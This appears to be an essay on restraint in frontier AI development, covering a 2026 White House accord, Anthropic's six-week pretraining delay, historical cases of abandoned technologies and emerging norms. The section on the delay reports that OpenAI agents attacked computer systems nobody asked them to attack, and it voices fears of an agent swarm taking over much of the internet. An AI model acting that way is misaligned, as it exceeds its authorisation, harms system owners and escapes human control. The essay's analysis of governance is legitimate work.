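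Even accurate scores might not predict restraint in AI. A sportsmanlike nationalist, who feels pride without fear, could take pride in a nuclear industry without wanting the bomb. In AI, the frontier model that makes a country proud is also the product that may be dangerous, so the same leader would have reason to build it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, appointed a minister for AI as early as 2017. Perhaps few leaders combine pride with fear, but pride alone is common.

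His theory also assumes that a national leader controls the programme. American presidents did not start the frontier AI companies, so a president's idea of the nation mainly affects whether the government tries to stop them. The beliefs of company leaders may matter more. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which divides the world into opposed camps, but he also wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety.

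National pride can support restraint too, as it did in Sweden's work for disarmament. Britain has tried something similar with AI, though its example shows that a country can be proud of its work on AI safety without giving anything up. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and he held the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. But he did not ask Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to stop building frontier models. In 2025 a new government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its ministers now talk more about national capability.

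### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to Basu, the accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

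The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. These steps are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

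A company could keep all these promises and still train its next model on schedule. Unlike members of the NPT, the companies have not promised to forgo anything. They have set no limit on capability or computing power for the auditors to check. The auditors can usefully report that a company follows its own safety rules, but those rules may allow it to build increasingly capable models.

The accord could matter more later. Companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors may find it awkward to dismiss them, just as Ukraine's 1990 declaration became awkward for politicians who wanted to keep the arsenal. The accord's text also mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei called it only "a start" at the signing. But David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility for safety, which is an argument against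 passing a law.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. According to Karpf, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably.

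The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described what Anthropic had done since. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees and can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. According to the explanation quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

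Anthropic's six-week delay is real restraint, because the company could have started the training and chose to wait. The delay's effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably small. Anthropic's other research continued, and any improvements it produced could go into the postponed model. Other companies did not stop either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

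Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland can both be right, since the delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead and still make little difference to the world.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimates that if companies did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the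 risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries would probably need an agreement.

It is hard to know why Anthropic chose to wait. The company may be acting from conviction, as Amodei says, and it has given something up, but it also benefits from a reputation for caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Rublee would probably call this social conformity rather than persuasion. The method works only as long as skilled researchers care about safety and have several employers to choose from.

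Some employees and rival companies seem to want a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points to an open letter by employees of the leading developers and to OpenAI's stated wish to pace development. Employees may be best placed to do what Thorsson's federation did in Sweden, because companies cannot easily replace them and they already work inside the organisations that make the decisions.

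### Technologies that people chose not to build

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that restraint over powerful technologies has been more common than many people think. They assume that if such a technology is possible, somebody will build it. Abandoned technologies are easy to overlook because they leave fewer traces than those people built and used. Later that year the researcher Katja Grace made a similar case in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, with examples including genetically modified food and human cloning.

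Four well-known cases show how different such restraint can be.

| Technology | Who held back, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | Biologists agreed to pause them in 1974 | Work resumed under safety rules after a conference in 1975 |
| American supersonic airliner | Congress stopped paying for it in 1971 | Britain and France put Concorde into service, but it sold very badly |
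| American biological weapons | President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969 | The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them and secretly broke it |
| New genetically modified crops in Europe | EU governments stopped approving them from 1998 to 2004 | Farmers in the Americas planted such crops widely |

Genetically modified crops in Europe are the closest parallel to AI in one respect, because private companies developed them for profit. Public opposition was effective because each new crop needed official approval, which governments could withhold. The supersonic airliner also depended on a government decision, because the federal government was paying most of the development costs. Both cases suggest that AI's opponents would gain more from a licensing law than from another petition.

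The DNA pause is closer to Anthropic's delay. Scientists stopped work for a limited time, used that time to agree on safety rules, and then resumed. But they were a small community that depended heavily on public research grants, whereas AI companies have shareholders and much more money at stake.

Sceptics can reply that restraint required little sacrifice in most of these cases. Concorde's poor sales suggest that Congress gave up little, and American officials doubted that biological weapons were of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. As with the bomb, not having a technology is evidence of restraint only if somebody wanted it. None of the four technologies promised profits on the scale that investors expect from AI.

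The comparison with Europe also shows the limits of restraint in one place. Europeans who disliked modified crops could avoid growing them whatever farmers did in Argentina, but a country that stopped building frontier AI would still be exposed to the mistakes of countries that continued.

### Is a norm against building frontier AI forming?

A norm against misusing AI is much easier to find than one against building it. Hardly anyone defends using AI to make biological weapons or hack hospitals, and companies try to prevent such uses. The White House accord is about controlling models once companies have decided to build them. Amodei's essays are about building them carefully, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Wan and Solingen found a similar gap between the norm against using nuclear weapons and the norm against acquiring them.

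Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want a norm against building superintelligence, at least until their conditions are met. If they were succeeding, developers would probably hide their work or deny its purpose. Instead, companies compete openly to have the most capable model. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" where they had said "AI". This makes the campaigners' task harder, because in official American usage a ban on superintelligence would now sound like a ban on all AI.

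There are weaker signs of a change. Amodei justifies building frontier AI by warning that authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. People usually offer a justification when they think their audience expects one, as India did when it called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. Executives who once promised only faster progress now say publicly that progress may need to slow. But a company that expects regulation or wants to hold back its competitors might say the same.

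A narrower norm may have a better chance. Amodei argues that no company should let AI models build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. Companies could accept this rule without giving up their business, because it would prohibit only one way of developing AI. But it would be hard to enforce, because developers already use AI for much of their research and nobody has agreed on how much human involvement is enough. If the first company to break the rule announces the result proudly and its rivals hurry to copy it, that will show that no such norm exists.
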